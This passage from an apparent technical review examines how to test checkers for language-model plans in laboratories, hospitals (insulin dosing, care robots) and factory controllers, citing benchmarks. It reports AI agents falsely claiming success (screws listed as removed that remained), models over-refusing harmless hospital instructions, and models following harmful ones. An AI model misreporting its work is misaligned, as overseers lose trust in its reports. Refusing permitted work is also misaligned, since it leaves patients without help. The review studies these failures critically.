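Unlike these researchers, an approver needs to know how often a plan that passes in simulation fails on the equipment. Correlations across policies don't measure that rate, so the laboratory has to run some plans that passed and count the failures. For Darvish and colleagues' pick-and-place task, 9 successes in 12 real trials give a 95% Wilson interval of 47% to 91% for the success rate. The laboratory should also try some rejected plans, on a testbed where failure is harmless. Otherwise it will never discover good plans that were rejected only because of an error in the simulation.

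For a quantity such as temperature, the laboratory can measure the simulator's error and build it into the rule. Suppose it compares 59 varied heating runs with their simulations, and the real flask is never more than 4 °C hotter than predicted. The laboratory can then be 95% confident that at most 5% of similar runs will exceed that error. The calculation is the same as for a checker that finds 59 of 59 faults. If the flask must stay below 70 °C, the checker should reject any plan with a simulated temperature above 66 °C. If a 5% risk is too high, the margin should be wider.

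### Correct verdicts about the wrong property

A checker can be accurate and still miss an error that it doesn't test for. PRISM's digital twin, for example, correctly showed that the robots could carry out the plan with the missing peeling step, and more accurate collision detection would not have revealed the omission.

The problem is common when a language model writes the formal description that the checker uses. Zhang and colleagues cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which GPT-4o turned English descriptions into formal planning problems. Software could solve 94.4% of these problems, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original text. For most of the others, a validator could therefore confirm that a plan was correct even though it solved a different problem from the one described. Newer models probably do better than GPT-4o, but the fact that a formal problem can be solved is still poor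 evidence that it matches the original description.

Injected faults will not reveal a mistranslated rule if the tester derives them from that same rule. For example, the mistranslated centrifuge rule accepts a vial that once had a stopper, even if the stopper has since come off. A tester who works from the formula will inject a vial that never had a stopper, and the checker will catch it. The checker will miss a vial whose stopper was put on and then removed, a fault that a tester may think of when working from the written safety protocol.

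Following a method from requirements engineering, Samani and Atkeson recommend tracing every statement in the specification to the requirement it came from, then looking for requirements that the specification omits or contradicts. The laboratory can count these omissions and contradictions. It can also switch off one rule at a time and rerun its test plans. If no verdict changes, either no test plan covers that rule or another rule catches the same faults, and the laboratory should find out which.

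### A procedure for a laboratory

1. **Decide what counts before testing.** List the hazards, and set a target miss rate for each level of severity and a tolerable false-alarm rate. Also set the latest moment at which an alarm still counts. RABIT's alarm for the held vial would have been worthless even if it had come just after the crash.

2. **Collect faults from outside the checker.** Good sources are the written safety protocol, accident records and plans that the laboratory's own language model got wrong. Someone who has not read the checker's rules should choose them, and two people should label the plans independently. Include plenty of good plans, especially unusual ones.

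3. **Keep some cases locked away.** The builders can use one set to improve the checker, but the final score should come from another that they have never seen. Once they have studied its failures, that set is useful only for confirming that old faults stay fixed.

4. **Use enough cases.** The table shows how many different faults a test needs to support a target miss rate with 95% confidence. The laboratory has to choose the column in advance, since adding cases until the result looks good defeats the calculation. The same numbers apply to good plans and the false-alarm rate.

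| Highest acceptable miss rate | Faults needed, none missed | Faults needed, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A good checker can still fail a test that requires it to catch all 59 faults. If its true miss rate is 1%, it has about a 45% chance of missing at least one. Using 93 faults and allowing one miss reduces its chance of failing to about 24%.

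Few laboratories could collect 2,995 different faults, so for the worst hazards most will need to rely on something other than test results, such as an interlock or a barrier. A second checker helps less if it misses the same faults as the first. Two checkers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% only if their misses are independent, and Samani and Atkeson warn that language models with similar training or the same context can make similar errors. The laboratory should therefore run both checkers on the same faults and count the ones that both miss.

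5. **Record each stage separately.** In the block experiment, the 40 valid first plans are a measure of GPT-4 alone, and the 88 valid plans after repairs are a measure of GPT-4 and the validator together. A laboratory that keeps only the final versions will not notice if its planner gets worse.

6. **Retest after every change.** Like KnowNo's calibration, a measured rate may no longer hold after a new model version, different instructions, an edited rule, a replaced instrument or a new type of experiment. The laboratory should note everything that changed. Samani and Atkeson describe a move to a new 3D printer that also changed the documents the models received, which makes any difference in performance hard to explain.

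7. **Keep sampling accepted plans.** Nobody normally looks again at a plan that passed, so misses can go unnoticed until something breaks. An expert should examine a random share of accepted plans before they run, without being influenced by the checker's verdict. If the expert finds no unsafe plan among 59, the unsafe share of accepted plans is probably below 5%. If one turns up, the laboratory should add its fault to the test set and find out why the checker missed it.

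## Applying the checks in health care

A research laboratory can learn how often its checkers fail by letting some bad plans go wrong on cheap equipment. A hospital can do this with its instruments and robots, but not with its patients. The closer a plan comes to a patient's body, the more its approval depends on simulation and on rules suited to that patient.

### Hospital laboratories and medicines

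A hospital laboratory uses many of the same machines as a research laboratory, including liquid handlers and centrifuges, so the rules about doors, stoppers and volumes can apply almost unchanged. But RABIT, PRISM and AEGIS all come from research laboratories, so a hospital would have to repeat their tests on its own equipment.

In health care, the main addition to the checks is patient identity. If a robot swaps two tubes, two patients may get each other's results, and a checker that tests only collisions and volumes will accept the plan. The checker's state therefore has to record which patient each tube belongs to. A barcode scan at every transfer would provide this information directly, so the checker would not have to infer it from earlier commands.

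A robot delivering medicine needs a similar check at the bedside. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) includes a test instruction to give patient A the medicine labelled for patient B. A precondition that the label matches the patient's wristband would block this, whatever plan the language model produced. Preparing a medicine is harder to check because the safe dose can depend on the patient's weight, kidneys and other medicines. A single limit for each drug, like the Hein Lab's 10 mg limit for its dosing device, could allow a child to be given an adult dose.

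### Robots that care for patients

Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 language models as controllers of a mobile robot in a simulated hospital room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. The models could use 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. Each model received 270 harmful instructions that conflict with the American Medical Association's ethical principles, such as an instruction to ignore an emergency alarm. A mock server acknowledged every action, so no checker screened the models' actions before they reached the robot.

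On average, the models violated the principles in 54.4% of cases. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open ones. The Claude models had the lowest average of any family, at 13.5%. Newer models tended to do better. The test included no models released after April 2026.

Two inexpensive remedies did little. Extra training on medical text lowered the violation rate in only 7 of 14 models. A reminder to behave responsibly lowered the average violation rate for the 17 worst models from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also made one small medical model refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

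The models were least likely to refuse instructions that sound reasonable. One example is an instruction for the robot to immediately increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine. The same instruction could be correct if it came from the patient's doctor, so the checker needs information about who is speaking and what that person is allowed to change. A hospital could require an authorised staff member to confirm every change to a device's settings.

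Refusal can also harm a patient who needs help. The models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. A hospital should measure how often a model refuses harmless instructions and how often it accepts harmful ones, as a laboratory would for any checker.

These results concern how the robot responds to requests, and the team assumed that it carried out its skills correctly. A robot that accepts a proper request to bring water could still spill it on a patient. GPT-5.4 also judged all the responses, and the researchers checked 45 of them by hand.

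For the robot's own behaviour, *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* starts from two international standards, ISO 13482 for personal care robots and ISO 12100 for risk assessment of machinery. This is sensible because the people who wrote them did not know which hazards this checker would handle well. The paper's 230 test tasks come from experts. A rehabilitation robot that moves a patient's arm would also need limits on force and range of motion for that patient. Fixed software should enforce these limits, because a language model that takes seconds to respond is too slow to prevent a painful movement.

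Tests of language-model plans for surgical robots are hard to find. The surgical simulator Cosmos-Surg-dVRK compares trained controllers, so its results are of little help in judging whether a written surgical plan is safe. For now, approving such a plan would have to depend on a surgeon's judgement.

### Insulin plans for a particular person

The most detailed evidence comes from type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes too little insulin to control blood glucose. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that adjusts the dose. The wearer still has to take extra insulin for meals and change settings for events such as exercise. Too much insulin can lower glucose to a dangerous level, and a reading below 70 mg/dL counts as low.

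Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Personalized open world plan generation for safety-critical human centered autonomous systems*, had language models write plans for the wearer. A plan lists a day's meals, insulin doses and changes to the device's settings. The basic formula for a meal dose is:

dose = carbohydrate / carbohydrate ratio − insulin on board

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and insulin on board is the insulin still active from earlier doses.

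According to the study, such a plan may be physically infeasible, feasible but unsafe, or safe for an average user but unsafe for the actual user, for example because pregnancy has changed how her body responds to insulin.

A simple arithmetic mistake can make a plan unsafe. In one study, OpenAI's o4-mini was given six worked examples in which insulin on board (insulin still active from earlier doses) reduced the dose. It was then asked to calculate the dose for a meal with 45 g of carbohydrate, at a ratio of 5 g per unit and with 2 units on board. The correct dose is 45/5 − 2 = 7 units, but the model added the 2 and recommended 11. If each unit lowers this person's glucose by 20 mg/dL, the four extra units could take it from 110 to 30 mg/dL. A program that recalculates every dose would catch the error.

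### Checking the plan against the person's own model

Banerjee and Gupta built a system that checks each plan on a simulated copy of the user:

1. Software fits a mathematical model of insulin's action to the person's recent sensor and pump data.
2. A language model, fine-tuned on 20,000 examples from a simulator, uses the fitted values to predict how insulin will act over the next few hours.
3. A chat model uses this prediction to write a plan.
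4. A diabetes simulator with the person's values runs the plan for 24 hours. The plan passes if glucose is below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of that time.
5. If the plan fails, a researcher returns the result to the model for another attempt. After two rounds without a safe plan, the automatic control shuts down and the person takes over.

Fitting the model to the person matters because people differ. For example, the value for how fast insulin spreads through the body averaged 0.098 in 10 people with type 1 diabetes and 0.072 in 24 pregnant women with the disease.

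The team tested 20 ordinary requests and 102 requests about unexpected situations. The unexpected situations were split equally among new activities such as interval training, lasting changes such as pregnancy, and departures from the plan such as eating a slice of tiramisu.

| Planner | Safe plans, ordinary requests | Safe plans, unexpected situations |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 20% | 14.7% |
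| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 25% | 30.4% |
| Llama 2 alone | 50% | 40.2% |
| Full system with Llama 2 | 100% | 91.2% |
| Full system without the safety check | 75% | 61.8% |
| Full system without fine-tuning | 100% | 39.2% |

The full system found a safe plan in 93 of the 102 unexpected situations. It also required about six user actions a day, compared with eight or nine for the models alone. This difference matters because people are more likely to skip steps in a demanding plan.

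In unexpected situations, removing the fine-tuning reduced performance more than removing the safety check. The check could still reject bad plans, but the model without fine-tuning rarely produced a good one within two rounds. A hospital that buys a good checker will therefore still need a planner that can produce plans suited to the patient.

### What the 91% measures

All the safety results come from simulation, and the simulator that scored the plans also helped choose them. The 91.2% is therefore the share of situations in which the system found a plan that its own check accepted. It doesn't show how many of those plans would be safe for a real person.

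The exercise plans are the most doubtful. Banerjee and Gupta state that researchers have not yet described how exercise changes the way glucose responds to insulin. If so, a model fitted to data from the hours before exercise may be wrong during and after it, which is when the plan needs checking.

The program's threshold of four per cent allows a plan to pass even if it leaves glucose low for almost 58 minutes a day. The paper's formal version of the rule, G(glucose > 70), is stricter and would reject a plan for a single low reading. Neither version sets an upper limit, although very high glucose is also dangerous.

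Errors in the fitted model could change the verdict. In replays of real records, simulated glucose typically differed from the measured value by 11 to 13 mg/dL, so a simulated 78 could easily be a real 66. In one comparison, the system set the device's target at 75 mg/dL on average, whereas people managing without it chose 105. It also recommended about twice as much correction insulin. Simulated glucose was below 70 mg/dL only 3% of the time, but the target was just 5 mg/dL above that threshold, which is less than the model's typical error. A clinician should review such a setting before anyone uses it.

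With the smaller model Phi 2, the system found safe plans in 69.6% of unexpected situations and entered its fallback mode, which shuts down automatic control, in 11.2%. The paper does not explain what happened in the other 19%, although it states that any plan outside the fallback mode is safe.

The team also used a neural network to search for a mathematical guarantee that glucose would stay within safe limits, and found one for 89.1% of the unexpected situations. But they trained the network on the same simulator and required only that its error be small, so this result is better read as a second simulated check than as a proof.

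### Newer models and a leaking pump

Newer models do better. In *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model controlled simulated patients' glucose by choosing one action an hour for three days. The 212 tasks included skipped meals, illness, faulty sensors and leaking pumps. The overall score, out of 100, combined time within a target range, avoidance of low glucose and steadiness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, and OpenAPS, an open-source program with fixed rules, scored 71.2. The other four language models scored lower than OpenAPS.

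The average lead is small, but results vary widely between tasks. In one task, a nine-year-old girl's glucose sensor showed about 94 mg/dL when her actual level was 50. Claude checked with a finger-prick test, gave her sugar and remembered the error the next day. Claude scored 72.8 on this task, and OpenAPS scored 48.5.

In another task, an adolescent's pump leaked and delivered only 15% of the insulin. Claude at first attributed the problem to unreported food or changing insulin needs, but after 13 hours it replaced the tubing set, which restored the full dose. When the leak returned on the second and third days, Claude kept adding insulin instead of replacing the set again. It requested 60 doses over the three days. Her glucose was in the target range 11% of the time, compared with 45% under OpenAPS.

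Her glucose never fell too low, but if someone had replaced the leaking set just before a large dose, the whole dose would have reached her. An execution monitor could require a pump check after several doses fail to have the expected effect. RABIT makes the same comparison of expected and actual state for a jammed door.

A single score, like a single danger counter, can hide danger. In Li and colleagues' formula, one extra percentage point of time with glucose below 70 mg/dL lowers the score by about 2.3 points, which 4.7 more percentage points of time in range would offset. An approver should set a separate limit for low glucose and reject any controller that exceeds it, whatever its total score.

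Fixed software can enforce some limits on every dose. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, places rules between a language model and the insulin pump. The rules cap total active insulin and block extra doses when glucose is below about 100 mg/dL and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute. The design is sensible, but a note describes the results as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics", so they are weak evidence that it works. The rules also cannot remove insulin that the pump delivered before glucose began to fall.

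A monitor that predicts hazards has more time to respond to them. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) combined safety rules with machine learning to forecast hazards in artificial pancreas systems and choose a corrective action. They reported no missed hazards on two testbeds and two sets of patient data. A similar monitor could supervise a language model as well as other kinds of controller.

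### How a diabetes simulator earned limited trust

The simulator in Banerjee and Gupta's study comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. According to Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it as a substitute for animal trials on 18 January 2008. Three months later, the FDA approved a human trial of an artificial pancreas based on simulation alone. The University of Virginia reported that this cut development from several years to six months.

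*Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that ordinary software tests can show that parts of a program work, but not how the whole program interacts with a patient's metabolism. The simulator represents that metabolism with equations for glucose and insulin, and adds sensor and pump errors. Its 300 virtual patients are split equally among adults, adolescents and children. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the developers drew each patient's values from distributions for people with type 1 diabetes, so that a controller had to work for a range of patients, not just an average one.

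The testing was also partly independent. According to Cobelli's slides, researchers sent their controller to the Jaeb Center, a separate organisation that had a full copy of the simulator and ran the virtual trials. This makes it harder for developers to keep adjusting a controller until it passes.

The simulator still had errors that only trials with patients revealed. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* reports that low glucose was much more frequent in real trials than in the 2008 version. The developers revised the simulator in 2013, but it still left out changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2017 version added these changes.

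The simulator's version therefore matters. Banerjee and Gupta cite the 2013 version for their 24-hour, three-meal plans. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version with 33 simulated patients and no daily variation. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* used an open-source copy with 30 simulated patients. A paper may call any of these FDA-approved, so an approver should ask for the version and the number of patients. DiabetSim, which Li and colleagues built, is a separate simulator, and the FDA's acceptance does not cover it.

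The acceptance also covers limited uses. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* lists the artificial pancreas, modified insulins and glucose sensors as examples, all before human trials. *Diabetes Technology* cautions that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in patients. It recommends using the simulator to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs. MLO's *FDA approves UVA-developed artificial pancreas* reports that the FDA approved the Virginia team's device for sale only after a large clinical trial.

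### Judging a medical simulation

The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) explains how to judge whether a simulation is credible enough to support a medical device submission. Exponent's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance Supporting Computational Modeling* (2022) defines credibility as trust in the model's ability to predict. The guidance draws on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. "V&V" stands for verification, which tests whether the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its predictions with real measurements.

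A training summary from MDIC (2024), a medical-device consortium, highlights three ideas in the standard: context of use, model risk and model credibility. The context of use is the simulation's role and scope in answering a particular question. Model risk depends on how heavily the decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk requires stronger evidence of credibility.

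The same diabetes simulator can therefore be credible for one purpose and not for another.

| | Preparing a controller for its first human trial | Approving a person's plan each day |
|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Can this controller go on to a supervised trial? | Can this person follow this plan at home today? |
| Context of use | Predict how the controller performs on a varied group of virtual patients | Predict this person's glucose under the plan for the next 24 hours |
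| Reliance on the simulation | Replaces animal tests; human trials follow | May be the only check |
| If the simulation is wrong | Staff can intervene during the trial | The person may be alone or asleep |
| Evidence needed | Predictions that match a varied group of patients | Predictions that match this person, including during illness and exercise |

The 2008 acceptance belongs in the middle column, while Banerjee and Gupta's system needs the evidence in the last one.

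The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. It excludes standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A developer could use the guidance to defend the equations in a glucose simulator, but not to defend a language model that writes or judges the plan.

A system that chooses insulin doses would also have to meet the rules for medical devices. Banerjee and Gupta expect certification to require safety guarantees that language models cannot yet provide. They warn that people might then use such systems outside any approved purpose, and argue against this until the guarantees exist. In the European Union, a developer would face separate rules for medical devices and for AI, and the FDA's acceptance of a simulator would not satisfy them.

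### What has to change for patients

Much of the laboratory method still works in health care, but several parts need to be redesigned. A patient's state can include glucose, active insulin and the condition of the pump, and rules can limit each dose. *DiabAgent* already injects leaks and sensor errors as faults.

The checker's model of the patient can become inaccurate because the important values are hidden and change over time. Insulin needs can change within a day, through illness or over a pregnancy, so a check that was right last month may no longer be. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (2026) warns that long use can bring a medical device into conditions that nobody tested. The checker should compare its predictions with the patient's readings and stop approving plans when the difference grows too large.

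Patients also choose whether to follow a plan. The simulator in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the software's output as a recommendation that the patient may not carry out. A checker for insulin plans should at least test what happens if the patient takes the dose but skips the meal.

Better information can make a plan safer, but it may also be private. In *DiabAgent*'s test of a leaking pump, with hourly decisions, Claude scored 55.2 with device readings alone, 60.1 with meal records and 98.4 with written descriptions of events. Each score comes from a single run, but the difference is large enough that developers may want to collect everything. Descriptions of a person's day can reveal alcohol use, illness or pregnancy, and DESPITE found that models handle privacy worse than physical danger. Fixed rules should therefore control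 who can see the records. A rule should also require the checker to confirm consent before every action that needs it, because a patient can withdraw consent halfway through a plan.

Medical guidance can also conflict. Banerjee and Gupta cite advice to watch for low glucose after aerobic exercise and eat a snack if it occurs, but to watch for high glucose after interval training and take insulin. A football match includes both kinds of exercise. Target ranges also differ. A steady 160 mg/dL is within the usual range of 70 to 180 but above *DiabAgent*'s range of 72 to 144. Someone with clinical responsibility has to decide which rule takes priority for each patient, and the checker should record that decision.

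Some harm cannot be undone. For example, stopping an insulin pump does not remove the insulin already in the body, which acts for hours. Stopping the pump for too long is also dangerous because the patient still needs insulin. Banerjee and Gupta's fallback hands control to the patient, who may be asleep. Sarkar's fallback returns the pump to a preset low dose and calls for help, which seems safer in most situations, provided the pump still works.

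Finally, no testbed can replace the patient. A hospital can replay old records, but they show only how glucose responded to the doses the patient received. It can also have the model write plans that nobody follows and ask clinicians to compare these with their own plans. This would expose many bad plans without risk, but the effects of plans that look good would remain unknown. The first people to follow those plans should do so in a clinic, where staff can measure glucose independently and treat low glucose within minutes.

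## Applying the checks in industrial control and other hazardous work

A factory can guard against a bad plan more easily than a hospital can, because it can test the plan on a simulated plant first, and separate equipment often stops the process if the plan goes wrong. But an industrial program may control heavy loads or hot chemicals, and it may run thousands of times a day, so even a rare fault will probably occur eventually.

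### Operating a control panel from its manual

MACOPlanner (2026) writes plans for operating a control panel. It compiles the manual into operating rules, checks each plan against them and repairs plans that fail. Its reported success rates range from 62.8% to 84.4% on Level-2 tasks and from 25.9% to 43.2% on Level-3 tasks. In the analysis of repairs, the system rejected 26.3% of runs. Rejection is a good result if the equipment is idle, but a running plant may need someone to act, so an operator has to be ready to take over.

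The panel had no industrial load attached, so the tests can show whether a plan leads to the right settings, but not what those settings would do to a motor or a furnace. A manual also covers only the device, not the plant around it. It may explain how to restart a pump, for example, but its writer could not know that someone is repairing the pipe downstream. Its rules need to be combined with the plant's own safety protocol.

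### Controller programs on a simulated plant

A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, controls most factory equipment. Many times a second, the PLC completes a cycle called a scan, in which it reads its sensors, runs its program once and sets its outputs, such as "close gripper".

In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested controller programs written by language models. After each scan, their simulator calculates how the program's outputs change the machines and workpieces. It then derives sensor readings from their new state for the program's next scan.

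In one of their examples, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. If the gripper closes slowly, though still within its permitted range, the lift rises before the gripper has secured the workpiece and leaves it behind. The commands are in the right order, so checking only the order would not reveal the error. The program should have waited for a sensor to confirm the grip.

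The benchmark has 100 tasks, based on relationships that the team found in 2,201 industrial files and documents. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks involve several functions of the same job, and hard tasks involve separate jobs that share equipment. Each program runs under several conditions, such as different response times, which gives 473 cases in all.

Kim and colleagues score each case for success and for safety. A program succeeds if the plant reaches the required state by the deadline, with the required events in the right order. A safety violation is recorded if the program breaks a safety constraint at any point, even if the plant recovers and the task succeeds. The table combines the success rates for moving equipment and handling materials, weighted by the number of cases. The violation rates exclude programs that never ran.

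| Model | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Violations, hard movement tasks | Violations, hard handling tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 24.5% | 65.1% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9% | 19.2% | 63.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5% | 13.7% | 75.0% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1% | 3.1% | 72.5% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 57.1% |

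GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate on hard movement tasks but completed none of them, so a low violation rate means little without the success rate.

Performance falls steeply from easy to hard tasks, but shared equipment may not be the only cause. The hard movement tasks average 128 input and output signals, compared with 9 for the easy ones, so some failures may come from the length of the job.

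Each model wrote its programs in one attempt, without running them or seeing any errors. A planner that could revise its program after a simulated failure might do much better, as several did with PRISM's digital twin.

### What the earlier checks let through

Before running a program, Kim and colleagues check that it has the permitted form and uses the right inputs and outputs. They then measure the Execution Gap, the share of accepted cases that fail the task or break a safety constraint. It was 37.3% for GPT-5.5 and 30.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

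Gemini does better on this measure, but the check accepted only 82.5% of its cases, compared with 98.2% of GPT-5.5's. Multiplying each acceptance rate by the share of accepted cases without a problem gives 61.5% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Gemini. GPT-5.5 therefore produced more programs that worked safely, but an approver who compared only the gaps would choose Gemini.

The team also adapted four published workflows that add checks such as compiling or formal verification, all using GPT-5.5. Between 40.7% and 48.8% of their accepted cases failed or broke a constraint, versus 39.2% for GPT-5.5 alone in the same comparison. None of the workflows consistently improved results on the simulated plant, but this does not prove that the extra checks are useless, because the workflows were adaptations with limited budgets.

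A program can pass verification and still be useless. In one case, a workflow called Agents4PLC wrote a program for releasing a workpiece onto a receiver, along with the properties for checking it. The workflow misinterpreted a sensor, so both the program and the properties required the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go. The receiver could not confirm this until the gripper had let go, so the program passed verification but waited forever.

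Li and colleagues cite similar evidence from 2024, when Koziolek and colleagues found that generated tests for control software often contained wrong assertions. Published verification rates need the same caution because they don't show how many of the programs would do their job in a plant. For example, *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) cites a framework using GPT-4o that reached a "verifiable rate" of 68% on 16 easy programming tasks and 42.3% on seven medium ones.

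A stuck gripper mostly costs time, but a poor property can also let a harmful program through. Suppose a reactor needs cooling while a chemical flows in, and an engineer writes the obvious rule for its valves:

G(feed_open → cooling_open)

A program that closes both valves at the same time obeys this rule, but the chemicals already in the reactor continue to react and may overheat without cooling. The rule should require cooling for as long as the reaction can produce heat, so the checker needs a temperature reading or a model of the reaction. The formula has no logical error, and a model checker would pass the harmful program. An engineer is more likely to notice the mistake by asking what could overheat the reactor than by rereading the formula.

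### How far to trust the simulated plant

Kim and colleagues tested their evaluator more thoroughly than most teams do. Correct reference programs passed in all 473 cases. To check that the evaluator also accepted other correct solutions, the team ran 72 alternative programs, which passed in all 378 cases. They then wrote 542 faulty programs, each designed to break a particular rule, and the evaluator flagged the intended violation in every one.

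These tests show the rules work as written, but like RABIT's first trial, they provide little evidence about hazards the rules don't cover. Four practitioners with at least five years' experience also reviewed the task descriptions, which led to changes in 18 of them.

It is less certain that the simulated machines behave like real ones, because nobody has compared their responses with measurements from physical equipment. The simulator also leaves out contact forces and bending, so it would not show a gripper crushing a part. A plant could use this kind of test to reject programs, then try the remaining ones on its own equipment with the dangerous energy switched off.

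### Digital twins in factories

Unlike the twins described so far, some factory digital twins connect a language model to the machines. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes a twin that gives the model sensor readings, descriptions of the equipment, and functions it can call to operate the equipment. The model can then plan from the current state of the factory and adapt when something changes.

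This arrangement does not by itself test a plan. If the twin shows an empty conveyor when a part is still on it, the model will plan as if the conveyor were empty, and a checker that reads the same twin will accept the plan. The limitations Xia lists include dependence on precise digital representations and the continued need for people to step in under safety-critical conditions. An approver should therefore ask for at least one check that does not rely on the twin, such as a light barrier across the conveyor.

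Liu, Fernandez-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Neuro-Symbolic Planning and Commissioning*, use a digital twin for testing. A language model interprets the operator's command, but fixed software verifies and orders the steps. People can inspect the plan in the twin, change it and have it verified again before a robot moves. The method had higher task success than the ten others it was compared with, and removing the symbolic verification made it perform worse.

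Robot manufacturers' own simulators can serve the same purpose. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a system that writes programs for ABB robots. It draws on ABB's reference manual and 106 validated examples from a vehicle company, runs each program in ABB's simulator, RobotStudio, and returns any errors to the model. Li and colleagues report that these runs exposed faults that checks of the program text had missed, namely unreachable positions and a suction gripper that let go at the wrong height.

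Engineers also rely on seeing the robot move. In a case study that Li and colleagues cite, four engineers who program ABB robots finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with a coding agent and 14 of 21 without it. They missed having visual feedback from the simulated workstation. Four people are too few to settle whether such agents save time, but a company that removes the simulator's display to automate the work may lose a check that its engineers made without being asked.

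### Changing the description to make a plan possible

Formal planners are good at detecting that a job is impossible, but their explanations are hard to read. In *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026) add language models to such a planner for a modular production system. The models translate requests, explain the planner's results and suggest changes to the description of the machines.

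The system handled all four solvable planning cases correctly and proposed concrete repairs in three of the four unsolvable ones. In five other cases, it reached a workable plan by changing the description with the user's approval.

The last result is useful because the description sometimes needs changing, such as when someone has installed a new drill. It is also slightly worrying, because a planner can make an impossible plan pass by listing a machine as able to lift more than it can. The formal planner will then correctly prove that the plan works in the factory as described, even though it can't work in the real one. A plant should treat every such change as a change to the checker, and have it approved by someone who knows the machine, not just by the user who wants the job done.

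### Confirming that the work happened

Taking apart used products suits a flexible planner because each product arrives in a different condition. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning* (2025) tests plans in which several robots remove components in a required order. It uses 200 real scenes and 600 operator requests, and scores whether the next task and the whole sequence are correct.

An agent can follow the correct sequence of steps and still fail to remove a part. Li and colleagues describe a study of a physical machine for dismantling electric-vehicle batteries, in which an agent kept its own list of removed screws. In one set-up, 11 of the 13 failures on the harder task were false reports of success, in which screws listed as removed were still in the battery. If the next step is to lift the cover, the checker should require a camera image or a force measurement to confirm that the screws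 are out, because the list shows only what the agent has marked as done.

### Keeping the language model out of the fast loop

A language model responds too slowly to control a motor directly, so Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend using it as a slow supervisor. The model sets targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, and a conventional controller, which engineers can prove is stable, makes the fast adjustments. If the model fails to respond, the controller continues with the last settings.

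The model may also answer wrongly. Let δ be the error in a setting and Δu the resulting error in the controller's output. If the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the setting, then:

|Δu| ≤ L · |δ|

Suppose a controller opens a steam valve by up to 2 percentage points for every extra degree in its target temperature. If the target is 10 °C too high, the valve opens at most 20 points too far. As long as the errors stay small, engineers can treat them like any other disturbance, such as a draught cooling a tank.

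A language model has no built-in limit on the size of its errors, and it can write 700 as easily as 70. Fixed software can impose a limit by accepting only targets between, say, 60 and 80 °C. If the correct target is also in that range, the error can be at most 20 °C. But an accepted target may still be wrong for today's mixture, and keeping the last settings may be wrong after a pump has failed.

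Du and Chan call their argument a design template, not a theorem. They say the field's central open problem is the general lack of formal stability proofs, so a supplier who claims that such a system is stable should be able to show the proof for the specific plant.

The same separation works for slower decisions. In *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a language model can propose repairs and temporary constraints for a group of robots, but fixed software must verify each proposal before it takes effect.

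### Protections that work without the checker

Hazardous industries already have safeguards that many research laboratories lack. A plant normally starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers and operators go through the process part by part and ask what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what would stop it. A hazard analysis would give a laboratory better rules than three months of recorded commands would, because it includes accidents that have not happened yet.

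The plant then installs protection that is independent of normal control. For example, a separate pressure sensor may close a separate valve when the pressure gets too high, whatever the main controller is doing. This protection still works if the planner writes a bad plan and the checker accepts it. It is no longer independent if both systems share a sensor or if the planner can change the pressure limit, so generated programs should have no access to that limit.

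IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets required failure rates for such protection at four safety integrity levels (SILs). The required rates also depend on whether the plant needs the protection more than once a year.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
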